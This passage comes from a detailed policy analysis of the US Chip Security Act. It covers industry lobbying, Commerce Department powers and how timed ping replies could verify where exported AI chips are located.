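Testing first makes sense because if a check often failed in compliant data centres, BIS would have to investigate many false alarms, and real smuggling could go unnoticed among them. But the letter proposed no deadline for the review, and Congress would have had to take up the bill again afterwards.

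The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the associations' demand for proof "at a global deployment scale" before allowing deployment a "Catch-22". It also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". This weakens the claim that such checks are infeasible, but the checks could still be untested.

The June 2026 text would allow Commerce to avoid the Catch-22 by starting with a limited trial. For example, Commerce could require location pings for a year from chips sold to new buyers in Malaysia, compare the results with site visits, and accept audits everywhere else in the meantime.

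The letter also raised two practical objections. Many data centres have no reliable internet connection, though audits would mostly solve this problem. And Chinese companies can use restricted chips without smuggling them, over the internet or by sending staff to a data centre abroad. This is a reason to control access too, but smuggled chips remain just as useful to the companies that buy them.

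The associations asked Congress to give enforcement agencies more money and intelligence tools as an alternative to new technology. Congress could do this and also pass the mandate. More inspectors would help with any version of the bill, especially one that relied on site visits.

### Who answers for a resold chip

The associations called the bill's reporting duties burdensome for companies with export licences. A licence holder might have sold a chip long before someone diverted it.

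Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, which sells the finished servers to a distributor. A reseller then supplies them to a data centre in Johor, whose owner resells them two years later. If the chips stop responding to pings, it is unclear which of these companies should investigate and which should tell BIS. Nvidia may have no contract with the current owner and no right to enter the building.

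Location verification could also increase Nvidia's legal risk, because its liability for a reseller's diversion of chips depends on what it knew. A seller that receives regular location data would find it harder to claim it had no warning, especially if it kept supplying a customer whose earlier chips had stopped reporting their location. The government would see this as one of the mandate's benefits, but it gives companies a reason to want clear rules about what they must do when a check fails.

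The June text leaves those rules to Commerce, so companies would not know their full obligations until Commerce issued them. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by protecting sellers that promptly report a failed check and had no part in the diversion.

### New weaknesses and foreign trust

A mechanism that reports a chip's location to the US government might also reveal it to a hostile government. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that companies would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so hackers who found a flaw in the mechanism might be able to locate chips in sensitive government and military facilities. The group was writing about the bill as introduced, but the concern has lasted. *Chip Wall* (Shao 2026), an article in a New York University law journal, also discusses the bill's cybersecurity risks.

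The level of danger depends on how a chip's location is verified. If a chipmaker built the mechanism into the firmware of every chip, a flaw would affect chips used in the United States as well as exported ones. If data centre operators installed it as separate software, the US military could choose not to install it, because the mandate covers only products that move to or within a foreign country. Audits and attestations would add no code, but they could create a different security risk, because hackers would have good reason to attack a central record of where every exported chip is.

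*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could degrade cybersecurity. Such a prohibition would address much of the objection. The June text is weaker because, although it doesn't require such features, it doesn't prohibit them.

Even a secure mechanism might put off foreign buyers if they distrust it. CSIS warns that measures like the Chip Security Act could erode the trust that American dominance in chips depends on unless Congress designs them carefully. *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, a commentary in the Indian technology magazine DQIndia, accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are. It objects to a government mandate, which it says would make Washington appear to be tightening its control over American AI technology. Buyers who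 saw it that way might turn to Huawei or another Chinese supplier.

Buyers may care less than the commentary suggests whether location verification comes from a company's tool or a government's mandate. Nvidia offers its Fleet Intelligence software partly so that customers can show BIS where their chips are. A customer in Jakarta who worries about American surveillance would probably worry about that software too.

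### Companies that support the bill

Companies are divided over the act. In June 2026, six companies wrote to congressional leaders to support it, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They said the act would make American chip companies more competitive by giving sellers and customers confidence that they were obeying the export controls. They expected that confidence to bring more sales, faster export approvals and access to new markets.

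The signatories work in tracking and verification, so a mandate could bring them customers. They may still be right, and they may know more than most about what such systems can do. But their forecast of higher chip sales is weak evidence, because they would profit from selling verification even if chip sales fell. The chipmakers' forecast of lost trust has a similar problem, since chipmakers would bear much of the cost and inconvenience.

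The six companies' hopes would also depend on Commerce, since there might be little demand for technical verification if the department accepted audits and attestations from most buyers.

### What Nvidia and its trade association spent

Nvidia spent about $350,000 a year on federal lobbying before 2025, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying and legislation. In 2025 it spent $4.97 million, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that studies corporate influence on government. It spent nearly $1 million in the first quarter of that year, when it was fighting the Biden administration's limits on chip exports, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*.

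| Quarter | Nvidia's federal lobbying | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | Nearly $1 million | Wccftech |
| April to June 2025 | About $0.8 million | Legis1's half-year total, less the first quarter |
| July to September 2025 | $1.9 million | Legis1 |
| October to December 2025 | About $1.3 million | Revolving Door Project's annual total, less the earlier quarters |
| January to March 2026 | $1.29 million | Revolving Door Project |

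According to the Revolving Door Project, the Semiconductor Industry Association spent $1.82 million on lobbying in 2025 and $450,000 in the first quarter of 2026, much less than Nvidia. Nvidia's spending was a small part of the technology industry's total, which Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) puts at $109 million.

These figures cannot show how much anyone spent lobbying on the Chip Security Act. Companies must disclose their total spending and the issues they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each issue. Nvidia's issues included AI, chip design and manufacturing, trade and energy. The bills Legis1 lists in its account of the third quarter of 2025 include the No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act, which would block exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a bill that would set uniform national rules for AI.

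Nvidia hired The Nickles Group, a lobbying firm, to lobby on issues that included semiconductor trade and "chip security laws", according to Congress.wiki, a site that summarises lobbying records. The site counts $320,000 across four filings involving the firm, but that sum also covers several other subjects, including competition policy.

The same limitation applies to Senator Jim Banks's claim that Nvidia spent $5 million to fight his GAIN AI Act. That figure is almost identical to Nvidia's disclosed spending on all federal lobbying in 2025. If Banks took his figure from that total, he attributed a year of lobbying spending on many issues to one bill.

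### Meetings and private lobbying

Much of the reported lobbying by Nvidia's leaders concerned sales to China, not location checks. Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang met President Trump and, separately, Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2025. Technology executives were then seeking several favourable policies, including limited sales of Nvidia's chips to China. The same day, news broke that lawmakers had left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. Huang and the senators may also have discussed the Chip Security Act, which was before their committee, but the public account of the meeting is about sales.

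Huang declined to testify at the committee's hearing on AI on 11 June 2026, then went to a private dinner with Republican senators. Elizabeth Warren criticised his choice of audience in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, but the statement does not establish what he and the senators discussed.

In September 2026, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the new defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site. Mills names the AI Overwatch Act as one of the targets. The companies had an obvious reason to oppose that act, which would ban some of their sales outright. They may also have wanted to weaken the Chip Security Act, which was in the same Senate package, but this is an inference.

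The most detailed account of private lobbying is CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, published on 1 December 2026. It reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run an effort costing nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Teter, a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, helped direct its lobbying. Unnamed sources told CBS News that he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

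CBS News's total does not match the disclosed figures for a single organisation. The association reported spending $2.27 million on lobbying from January 2025 through March 2026. Nvidia's own lobbying over the same period brings the sum to $8.53 million. The effort CBS described must therefore have lasted longer, involved other companies or included costs outside those filings.

The report suggests that Nvidia had considerable influence over the association that opposed the Chip Security Act. Nvidia's published policy on political activity says that joining a trade association, or sitting on its board, does not mean the company agrees with the association's positions. That is a fair caution about ordinary members, but it is less convincing if Nvidia's top lawyer was helping to direct the association's lobbying. However, the campaign that CBS News describes was about sales to China, not this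 bill.

### Industry requests and changes to the bill

Several of the associations' concerns from July 2025 correspond to provisions in Huizenga's amendment of 28 June 2026.

| What the associations wanted | What the June 2026 text does |
|---|---|
| A technical review led by NIST before any mandate | Gives Commerce seven months to study the options, then requires a rule |
| Only proven technology | Limits the first rule to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment |
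| An answer for data centres without internet access | Accepts audits and attestations |
| Lighter reporting duties | Lets Commerce decide whether companies must report failed checks |
| No new security flaws | Says the act does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that would seriously weaken cybersecurity |
| More resources for enforcement | Provides no money |

Despite the resemblance, the associations' letter came too late to have caused the changes. The draft substitute dated 15 July 2025, six days before the letter, already included the audits, the company certifications, the one-year deadline, and the clauses on kill switches and hardware changes. Companies may have asked for these privately in the two months after the bill was introduced.

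The study period and the optional reporting duty came later, so industry pressure could have produced them. But Huizenga had credited both industry and the administration with improving the March 2026 version, and Commerce had its own reasons to want discretion over a rule it would have to write and enforce. The reporting duty changed between 17 and 28 June, and no public document shows who asked for the change.

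The industry associations mainly wanted Congress to wait for the results of a technical review before deciding whether to have a mandate. Under the June text, Congress would instead impose the mandate first, and Commerce would then study how to carry it out.

### Nvidia's change of position

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's private session with House members, Nvidia announced a stricter approach to export compliance, including a new requirement that neoclouds outside the United States use Fleet Intelligence.

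Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites to confirm that its products were where they should be. It created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Nvidia, which had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, also changed its political position. It expressed confidence in Congress to set "appropriate limits" on which chips companies may export to countries of concern and in what quantities. It also supported legislation to give Commerce's new rules on remote access a firmer basis in law. But Nvidia can still oppose particular limits as inappropriate, and its promise to work with Congress against smuggling is not an endorsement of the Chip Security Act.

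The new requirement makes it harder for the industry to argue that location checks are infeasible. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, and Nvidia evidently believes that foreign neoclouds can use it. This does not show that a determined smuggler could not get around the software, and 100,000 is small compared with the 3.4 million chips that companies had sought licences to sell to China by May 2026.

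Nvidia's policy is also narrower than the Chip Security Act, which would cover every buyer abroad. The policy would apply to a cloud company such as Megaspeed, but it might not apply to a trading firm or a manufacturer that claimed to be buying servers for its own use.

For Nvidia, though, the act might add only a modest burden. Commerce could accept Fleet Intelligence, site visits or both as chip security mechanisms, and Nvidia would then mainly have to extend its current practices to more customers.

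## The executive branch's position and its existing powers

The Trump administration endorsed the idea of location verification in July 2025, but by early December 2026 it had issued no general rule requiring it. It probably could have, because existing law lets the Commerce Department impose most of what the Chip Security Act would require. The case for a statute therefore depends largely on whether Commerce would act without one and whether its rules would last.

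### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommended policies, on 23 July 2025. The plan calls on the Department of Commerce, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council to work with industry and "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute". The stated aim is to ensure that the chips "are not in countries of concern", which is narrower than knowing where every chip is. The House committee's text of H.R. 3447 adopted much the same aim in March 2026.

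A second recommendation is for Commerce to work with intelligence officials to identify the countries through which smugglers are moving chips. Commerce would then increase end-use monitoring there, especially where BIS has no export control officer.

The AI Action Plan uses the weak verb "explore" for location verification, and Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights* notes that the plan does not bind federal agencies. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the passage in stronger terms, as a task for Commerce to identify features "to impose on advanced chips". The plan did not specify how the technology would work or what it would cost, according to TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025).

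Michael Kratsios, who directs the science and technology office and helped write the plan, expected agencies to carry out its policies within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. In August 2025 he said officials were discussing "software or physical changes you could make to the chips themselves". Bloomberg's *US explores better location trackers for AI chips, official says* (2025) reports that he had not personally talked to Nvidia or AMD about this. Physical changes would go further than the bill's June 2026 text, which does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location verification. The twelve months Kratsios had allowed for carrying out the plan ended in July 2026 without a general location verification mandate.

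Location checks fit the administration's wider policy fairly well. Kratsios wanted to control the "highest end of semiconductors" while spreading American technology worldwide, according to Nextgov's *White House tech director breaks down plan to balance AI national security* (2025). Senator Cotton makes a similar case for the bill. The administration seems to hesitate less over the aim than over being obliged to pursue it.

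### What the administration has said about the bill

Huizenga said in March 2026 that his bill "directly supports" the Action Plan's recommendations, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He also credited the administration's technical assistance, in which agency staff usually comment on whether a draft would work and how it fits existing law. Agencies often give this assistance on bills they do not support, so it shows that the administration had engaged with the text but not that the administration wanted the bill passed.

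The Office of Management and Budget issued its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) on 21 July 2026, the day before the House passed its defence bill. The statement objects to more than a dozen of the bill's provisions, on subjects from shipbuilding to military trademarks, but does not mention chip exports. This omission is weak evidence that the administration consents to the chip measures, because they were in the Senate's draft rather than the House bill.

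The statement opposes several reporting requirements and limits on how the executive organises the armed forces. It also asks Congress to "significantly increase" the powers of the committee that reviews foreign investment. The administration would therefore probably welcome the Chip Security Act's new powers to collect information but dislike its deadlines.

The White House had opposed the GAIN AI Act much more directly in 2025. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) describes an administration focused on deregulation and exports while Congress sought tighter controls. The public record contains no comparable opposition to the Chip Security Act.

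The Nvidia scandal had changed the administration's tone by late November 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told CNN on 29 November that export controls would be "tightened up" if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. He said procedures for selling the next generation of chips would also become more rigorous. But Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026) notes that he repeatedly played down the affair. His condition was also odd, since federal prosecutors had been alleging such shipments for months.

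Hassett was promising tighter controls that the administration can impose itself, which is different from accepting a law. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI expected a bargain over the bills, which Marketplace interprets as Trump getting Jensen Huang back at Nvidia while lawmakers gain more control over chips. But Huang had already returned by then, so Congress could no longer bargain with his return.

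### Controls imposed without Congress

Commerce has repeatedly changed the rules on AI chips since the bill was introduced, using guidance, licences and regulations. On 13 May 2025, BIS published guidance on how smugglers divert chips, with warning signs for sellers, such as a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the chips it has ordered.

Under the export regulations, a seller has "knowledge" of a violation if it is aware of a "high probability" that one will occur. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement* advises companies to reassess their risks with that full definition in mind. BIS could issue guidance adding a buyer's refusal to run available location software to its list of warning signs. The guidance would create no new duty, but a seller that shipped to such a buyer anyway would find it harder to plead ignorance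 if the chips later turned up in China.

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued further guidance saying that companies need a licence to sell advanced chips to any firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the firm itself is located. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips without licences, though Trump officials disputed that any gap had existed. BIS could issue the guidance without waiting for Congress, but the dispute shows how uncertain a control can become when companies depend on the agency's reading of its own rules.

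Commerce has also attached conditions to large sales. In November 2025 it authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers, in addition to laboratory tests and volume limits for the seller. Checking that a chip is outside China would be pointless for the H200 sales, but the conditions show how extensively BIS can regulate a buyer's operations when it controls the licence.

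*Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian firms in November 2026 while federal investigators examined whether chips had been unlawfully rerouted. BIS's new licensing rule for Malaysia and four other countries took effect the same month. It lets BIS require location checks on sales in some of the countries that most worry the bill's supporters.

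### The powers Commerce already has

Section 1754 of ECRA lists what the commerce secretary may do. Six of its powers could support location verification.

| Power | Governing words in ECRA | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | "conditions or restrictions on United States persons and foreign persons" | Approve a sale only if the buyer accepts pings or audits |
| Compliance | "require measures for compliance with the export controls" | Set a standard check for all exporters |
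| Information | "require and obtain such information from United States persons and foreign persons" | Demand inventories and the results of checks |
| Identification | "identification of items subject to controls" | Register chips by serial number |
| Individual notice | "individually by specific notice" | Tell one seller that it needs a licence for a particular buyer |
| Residual power | "any other action as is necessary" | Fill gaps, unless another law forbids the action |

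Licensing is the strongest of these powers. If a server maker applies to send 1,000 Blackwell chips to Johor, BIS can approve the sale on condition that the chips respond to a weekly ping and that the data centre admits inspectors. The regulations require the licence holder to "communicate in writing the specific license conditions" to the companies those conditions bind. If the chips go missing, BIS can refuse the company's next application. Avellar and Grunewald likewise treat verification as a condition BIS could place on exports, carried out by the exporter, BIS or an accredited auditor. BIS has no accreditation system for such auditors yet.

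Individual notices, often called "is-informed" letters, are faster than general rules. BIS can use them to require a company to get a licence for certain sales because of "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" a prohibited activity. BIS stopped Nvidia's sales of A100 and H100 chips to China this way in August 2022, several weeks before it published a general rule. A letter could require a seller to apply for a licence before shipping to a suspicious reseller, and BIS could attach a location check to the approval.

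Under validated end-user programmes, BIS approves a trusted buyer in advance, and sellers can then ship to it without seeking a separate licence for each order. BIS created a version for data centres in 2024. Avellar and Grunewald note that data centres in this programme must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, which is already close to the attestation the bill would accept. BIS could extend the inventory requirement to other buyers by amending its general record-keeping rule.

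Finally, BIS can inspect foreign buyers. A buyer may be able to refuse, but BIS can then warn sellers by placing the company on its Unverified List, which also removes its access to licence exceptions. If the buyer's government keeps blocking the visit, BIS can move the company to the Entity List and require licences for its purchases. This threat works well against a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but poorly against a shell company that has already shipped its servers to China.

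### Where those powers run out

Licence conditions apply only to sales that need a licence. Many sales to close allies still do not need one, nor do sales in Malaysia and the other four newly licensed countries to buyers that are headquartered in the United States or have an American parent company. The bill would cover all of these sales.

BIS could close the gap by extending the licence requirement to every foreign country and creating an exception for chips with an accepted location check. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 also combined a worldwide licence requirement with exceptions. For chips made in Taiwan, BIS might also have to extend the foreign direct product rule to more destinations, which it could do itself because it writes that rule. Companies could object that, under ECRA, the government should use controls "only to the extent necessary" for national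 security and foreign policy, and that requiring licences for Japan or Britain goes beyond that. This objection would be stronger if smugglers had rarely used those countries.

#### Designers that are not the exporter

Nvidia may sell a chip to a Taiwanese server maker that later ships the finished server to Malaysia. The server maker would then need the licence, but only Nvidia could readily supply software that lets the chip respond to a ping.

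BIS could still influence Nvidia indirectly. If it approved only servers whose chips could answer pings, server makers would demand the software, and Nvidia would have to supply it or lose the sales. A rule that Avellar and Grunewald describe is a partial precedent for placing duties further up the supply chain. It requires chip factories to send BIS quarterly reports about some of the designers they manufacture for.

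A direct order to Nvidia to build a location feature into its chips would be harder to defend. Commerce would rely on its power to require "measures for compliance". Nvidia could argue that those words refer to measures such as screening customers and keeping records, and that Congress would have said so if it wanted BIS to dictate chip design. A licence exception for chips with the feature largely avoids this argument, because a company that left the feature out could still apply for an ordinary licence.

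#### Chips already sold

BIS has the least power over chips already delivered to buyers. It cannot add a condition to a sale that needed no licence and was completed in 2025. The chips usually remain subject to US controls, so the owner may need permission to send them to another country, and BIS can demand information about them. But a Malaysian company with no plans to buy more American chips has little reason to answer.

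BIS could require owners that want more chips to account for the ones they already have before it grants a new licence. A cloud company applying for 10,000 chips in 2027, for example, might have to show where its previous 20,000 were. The bill's information clause would make Commerce's authority clearer, but Commerce would still have little leverage over an owner that wanted nothing more from American suppliers.

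#### Challenges in court

ECRA exempts functions exercised under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on federal rulemaking. BIS therefore does not have to publish a proposal and take comments before issuing a rule. A company also cannot challenge a rule in court as arbitrary under that act. It could still claim that BIS had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers under ECRA, but such cases are difficult to win.

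The exemption makes a location rule easier both to issue and to withdraw. If a later secretary repealed the rule, supporters of location verification would have no better chance of overturning the repeal in court than chipmakers had of overturning the rule when BIS imposed it.

### How Commerce could write a rule within a year

Suppose Commerce began work on 4 January 2027. It could match the bill's likely deadline of December 2027 by taking these steps:

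1. **January and February.** BIS sends letters requiring licences for sales to the riskiest buyers in countries that do not yet need them. It adds location checks to new licences for Malaysia and the other countries in the November rule. It also asks chipmakers, server makers and cloud companies what checks they already run.
2. **March to June.** BIS drafts a general rule with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. ECRA does not exempt it from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which normally gives the public 60 days to comment on new reporting and record-keeping duties, followed by another 30 days during White House review.
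3. **July.** BIS publishes an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has answered comments. The rule requires a licence to send covered chips to any foreign country but gives sellers five months to prepare.
4. **August to November.** Companies install software and arrange audits, while BIS corrects problems that they report.
5. **December.** The licence requirement takes effect, with an exception for shipments that have an accepted check.

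The rule would centre on the exception, which might allow a company to ship a covered chip to an eligible country without a licence if it has arranged an accepted location check, recorded the chip's serial number and site, and agreed to tell BIS within 30 days about any failed check it cannot explain. China and other restricted destinations would remain under their existing controls.

A company that used the exception without arranging a check would have exported without a required licence. BIS could already punish that under ECRA, so the rule would need no new penalties.

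This timetable is plausible. Avellar and Grunewald chose their verification methods, which include site inspections and pings, partly because BIS or companies could implement them in about a year. But BIS would have to find the staff, and a requirement covering every foreign country could overwhelm it with licence applications if few shipments qualified for the exception. Limiting the rule to high-risk countries at first would be safer, though smugglers could move their purchases to countries the rule didn't cover.

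### Why pass a law if Commerce can act

The simplest reason for a statute is that Commerce can act but mostly has not, despite the Action Plan and Cotton's letters to Lutnick. A statute would require Commerce to do what the plan recommends and set a deadline.

The June 2026 text would require less than this suggests, because a reluctant secretary could still choose light checks. Even so, a general mandate would be more uniform than licence conditions, which BIS can vary by buyer. ECRA generally keeps licence information confidential, so competitors and the public might never learn which buyers had to accept checks.

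Missing the deadline might have few legal consequences. People who want to force a late agency to act usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the June text exempts BIS from that act. Congress would have to rely on hearings, subpoenas and its control of Commerce's budget. It could make the deadline firmer by requiring a licence to export covered chips to any foreign country if Commerce had not issued a rule in time. Chipmakers would then have a strong reason to want the rule on schedule.

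A better argument for the statute is that it would be harder to reverse than agency policy. The Trump administration dropped the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS also relaxed its policy on the H200 without a vote in Congress. A chipmaker asked to develop location software, or a data centre asked to install it, might reasonably hold back if the requirement could disappear after the next election or trade deal.

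The administration has already used chip controls in trade talks. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Trump officials had pledged to lift restrictions on Nvidia's H20 as part of a deal to secure rare-earth magnets from China. Beijing had summoned Nvidia the previous week over American plans for location tracking, so it might well ask Washington to abandon the checks in a future negotiation. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump on his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A president could trade away a rule on his own authority, but to trade away the bill's mandate he would need Commerce to make the findings required for a waiver or Congress to change the law.

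Commerce can also use this freedom well. It could offer Malaysia lighter checks in return for customs records and quick access for inspectors, then tighten them if chips kept disappearing. It could drop a method within weeks if hackers found a serious flaw in it. The bill preserves much of this freedom, but Commerce would mainly lose the option of requiring no check at all.

A rule can also take effect sooner than the bill's requirements. BIS could add a location check to the next licence it grants for Malaysia, while the bill's first mandatory checks might not begin until December 2027. The June text leaves Commerce's powers under ECRA intact, so the department could use those licences to test pings and audits before it had to choose between them for every country.

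## Can AI chips now on sale prove where they are?

The newest AI chips can probably prove their location to within a few hundred kilometres if the data centre cooperates. There is much less public evidence that this would work across thousands of data centres, or against someone with the skill to attack the chip itself.

The June 2026 text limits Commerce's first rule to techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment and does not direct the department to require hardware changes. If the rule included pings, they would therefore almost certainly have to work on existing chips, with new software or firmware at most.

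### How a timed reply limits distance

Ping-based verification is a short exchange between a chip and a landmark server:

1. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to compute a digital signature on that number.
3. The chip sends the signature back, and the server stops the clock.
4. The server checks that the signature came from the key registered for that chip.
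5. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number must be new and unpredictable each time. Otherwise the chip could sign the answers in advance, and an ordinary computer near the server could send them later.

The last step depends on the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space. Because the signal has to travel both ways, each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance:

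*greatest distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds*

A reply that takes 4 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 400 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be there, in Johor or on nearby Indonesian islands. It could not be in mainland China or on the island of Hainan. Hainan's nearest point is more than 1,900 kilometres away, so a reply over fibre from there would take at least 19 milliseconds.

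The chip is usually much closer to the server than the limit, because cables take indirect routes, network equipment delays traffic, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. The server cannot distinguish these delays from distance, so it counts every extra millisecond as another 100 kilometres. A chip in Johor, 30 kilometres from the server, might take 4 milliseconds to answer instead of the theoretical minimum of 0.3. The check would still rule out China, but it would not detect a move from Johor to Singapore.

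A reply can be delayed but cannot arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a slow reply does not show whether the chip is nearby or far away. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 kilometres of Singapore, an area that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. Congestion varies from minute to minute but the distance does not, so the server can send 100 challenges and use the fastest reply. If every reply is slow, the cause has to be investigated.

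The accuracy that the check needs depends on how close the landmark server is to China.

| Landmark server | Approximate distance to mainland China or Hainan | Longest reply over fibre that rules both out |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,900 km | 19 ms |
| Bangkok | 800 km | 8 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 ms |

Several milliseconds of ordinary delay would not matter in Singapore, but one extra millisecond would use up most of the margin in Hanoi. A cautious operator would also allow for radio and laser links, which carry signals at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond. This would reduce the limit to just under 13 milliseconds in Singapore and to less than 1 millisecond in Hanoi.

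The time a chip takes to sign therefore matters near a border. If signing took 10 milliseconds, it would add 1,000 kilometres to the limit. Engineers can avoid much of this increase by having the chip return a quick answer first, then sign a record of the exchange after the timing ends.

### Why researchers prefer timing to GPS

Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing, but its signals are weak indoors and fairly easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that timing would be much harder to fake and still precise enough for export controls.

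CSET's researchers compared ping-based verification, which relies on timing, with satellite positioning, physical inspections, inventory software and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only ping-based verification and physical inspections met all four criteria.

### What the method depends on

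The secret key must stay inside one chip, because any computer with a copy could answer in the chip's place from anywhere. Nvidia's recent data centre chips already contain unique keys for "remote attestation", a security feature that lets a chip prove its identity to a distant server. (This is unrelated to the attestations in the bill, which are statements by companies.) A convincing dummy server, like those in the Super Micro indictment, would fail a ping because it has no working chip to sign the challenge.

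The chip's firmware must also be trustworthy, because it controls what the chip signs and when. The chip itself must answer the timed message. If other software in the data centre answers instead, the response time shows only where that software is running.

Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to release a firmware update and set up landmark servers in or near the main data centre hubs. The servers have to be close to the chips, since a reply that takes 15 milliseconds to reach Tokyo from Osaka shows little about where the chip is. Operators must also protect the servers, because anyone who controlled one could falsify its measurements. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, which would avoid a conflict of interest for chipmakers.

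Finally, the chip needs a network path to the server. Many data centres route outside traffic through firewalls and intermediary computers, which add delay, though operators could open a narrow path for pings. Data centres with no outside connection would need another check, such as an audit. A chip also has to be installed and running to respond, so pings can't locate it while it is in a shipping container or warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald consider this a significant blind spot, and many diverted servers change hands at that stage.

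### What Nvidia's software shows

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. It had been demonstrating the feature privately for months, according to *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle. An Nvidia official said the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to locate a chip about as accurately as other internet services do. That accuracy is modest but would often be enough to identify the country.

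This software became Fleet Intelligence. In its own announcement that month, Nvidia emphasised other uses, such as monitoring power, temperature and errors. It said the service would be optional and installed by customers, and that its chips have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The two accounts are compatible, because software can estimate a location from message delays without a tracking device in the chip. Nvidia also had a reason to play the feature down, since China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned the company about possible backdoors.

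Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia's post introducing it says it mainly covers inventory, alerts and integrity checks. The integrity checks already perform part of ping-based verification. Daily or on request, each chip measures its firmware and settings, signs the results with a certificate stored on the device, and sends them to Nvidia, which checks them against the expected values. Chips in commercial use can therefore identify themselves to a remote server, but the post does not mention timing the reply to work out where they are.

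Operators supply at least some of the location information in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. The *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes "compute zones" as groups of machines in similar locations, such as the same data centre, state or country. In that version, users assigned machines to zones. In later versions, the operator's installed software supplies the zone when it enrols a machine, according to the *Inventory* page of Nvidia's product documentation. An operator could therefore label machines in Shenzhen as being in Johor.

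The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* also mention a data field called "location", formerly "geoLocation". Commerce would need to know how the service fills this field before accepting Fleet Intelligence as a chip security mechanism. The field would be independent evidence of a chip's location if the service based it on timed replies, but not if the operator typed it in.

The software can monitor Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but its signed integrity checks work only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. The Nvidia official told Reuters in 2025 that Blackwell had more security features for attestation and that Nvidia was examining options for earlier generations. Many of the chips already abroad are Hoppers, so a mandate that relied on Fleet Intelligence as it stood in May 2026 would leave them without a signed check.

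MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia in October 2026 whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarizes the magazine's report, Nvidia did not answer directly but replied that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion" of its products. A month later, Nvidia decided to require foreign neoclouds to use the software. This suggests that Nvidia considers Fleet Intelligence useful for compliance, but not necessarily that the software measures location well.

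### Evidence that the method works

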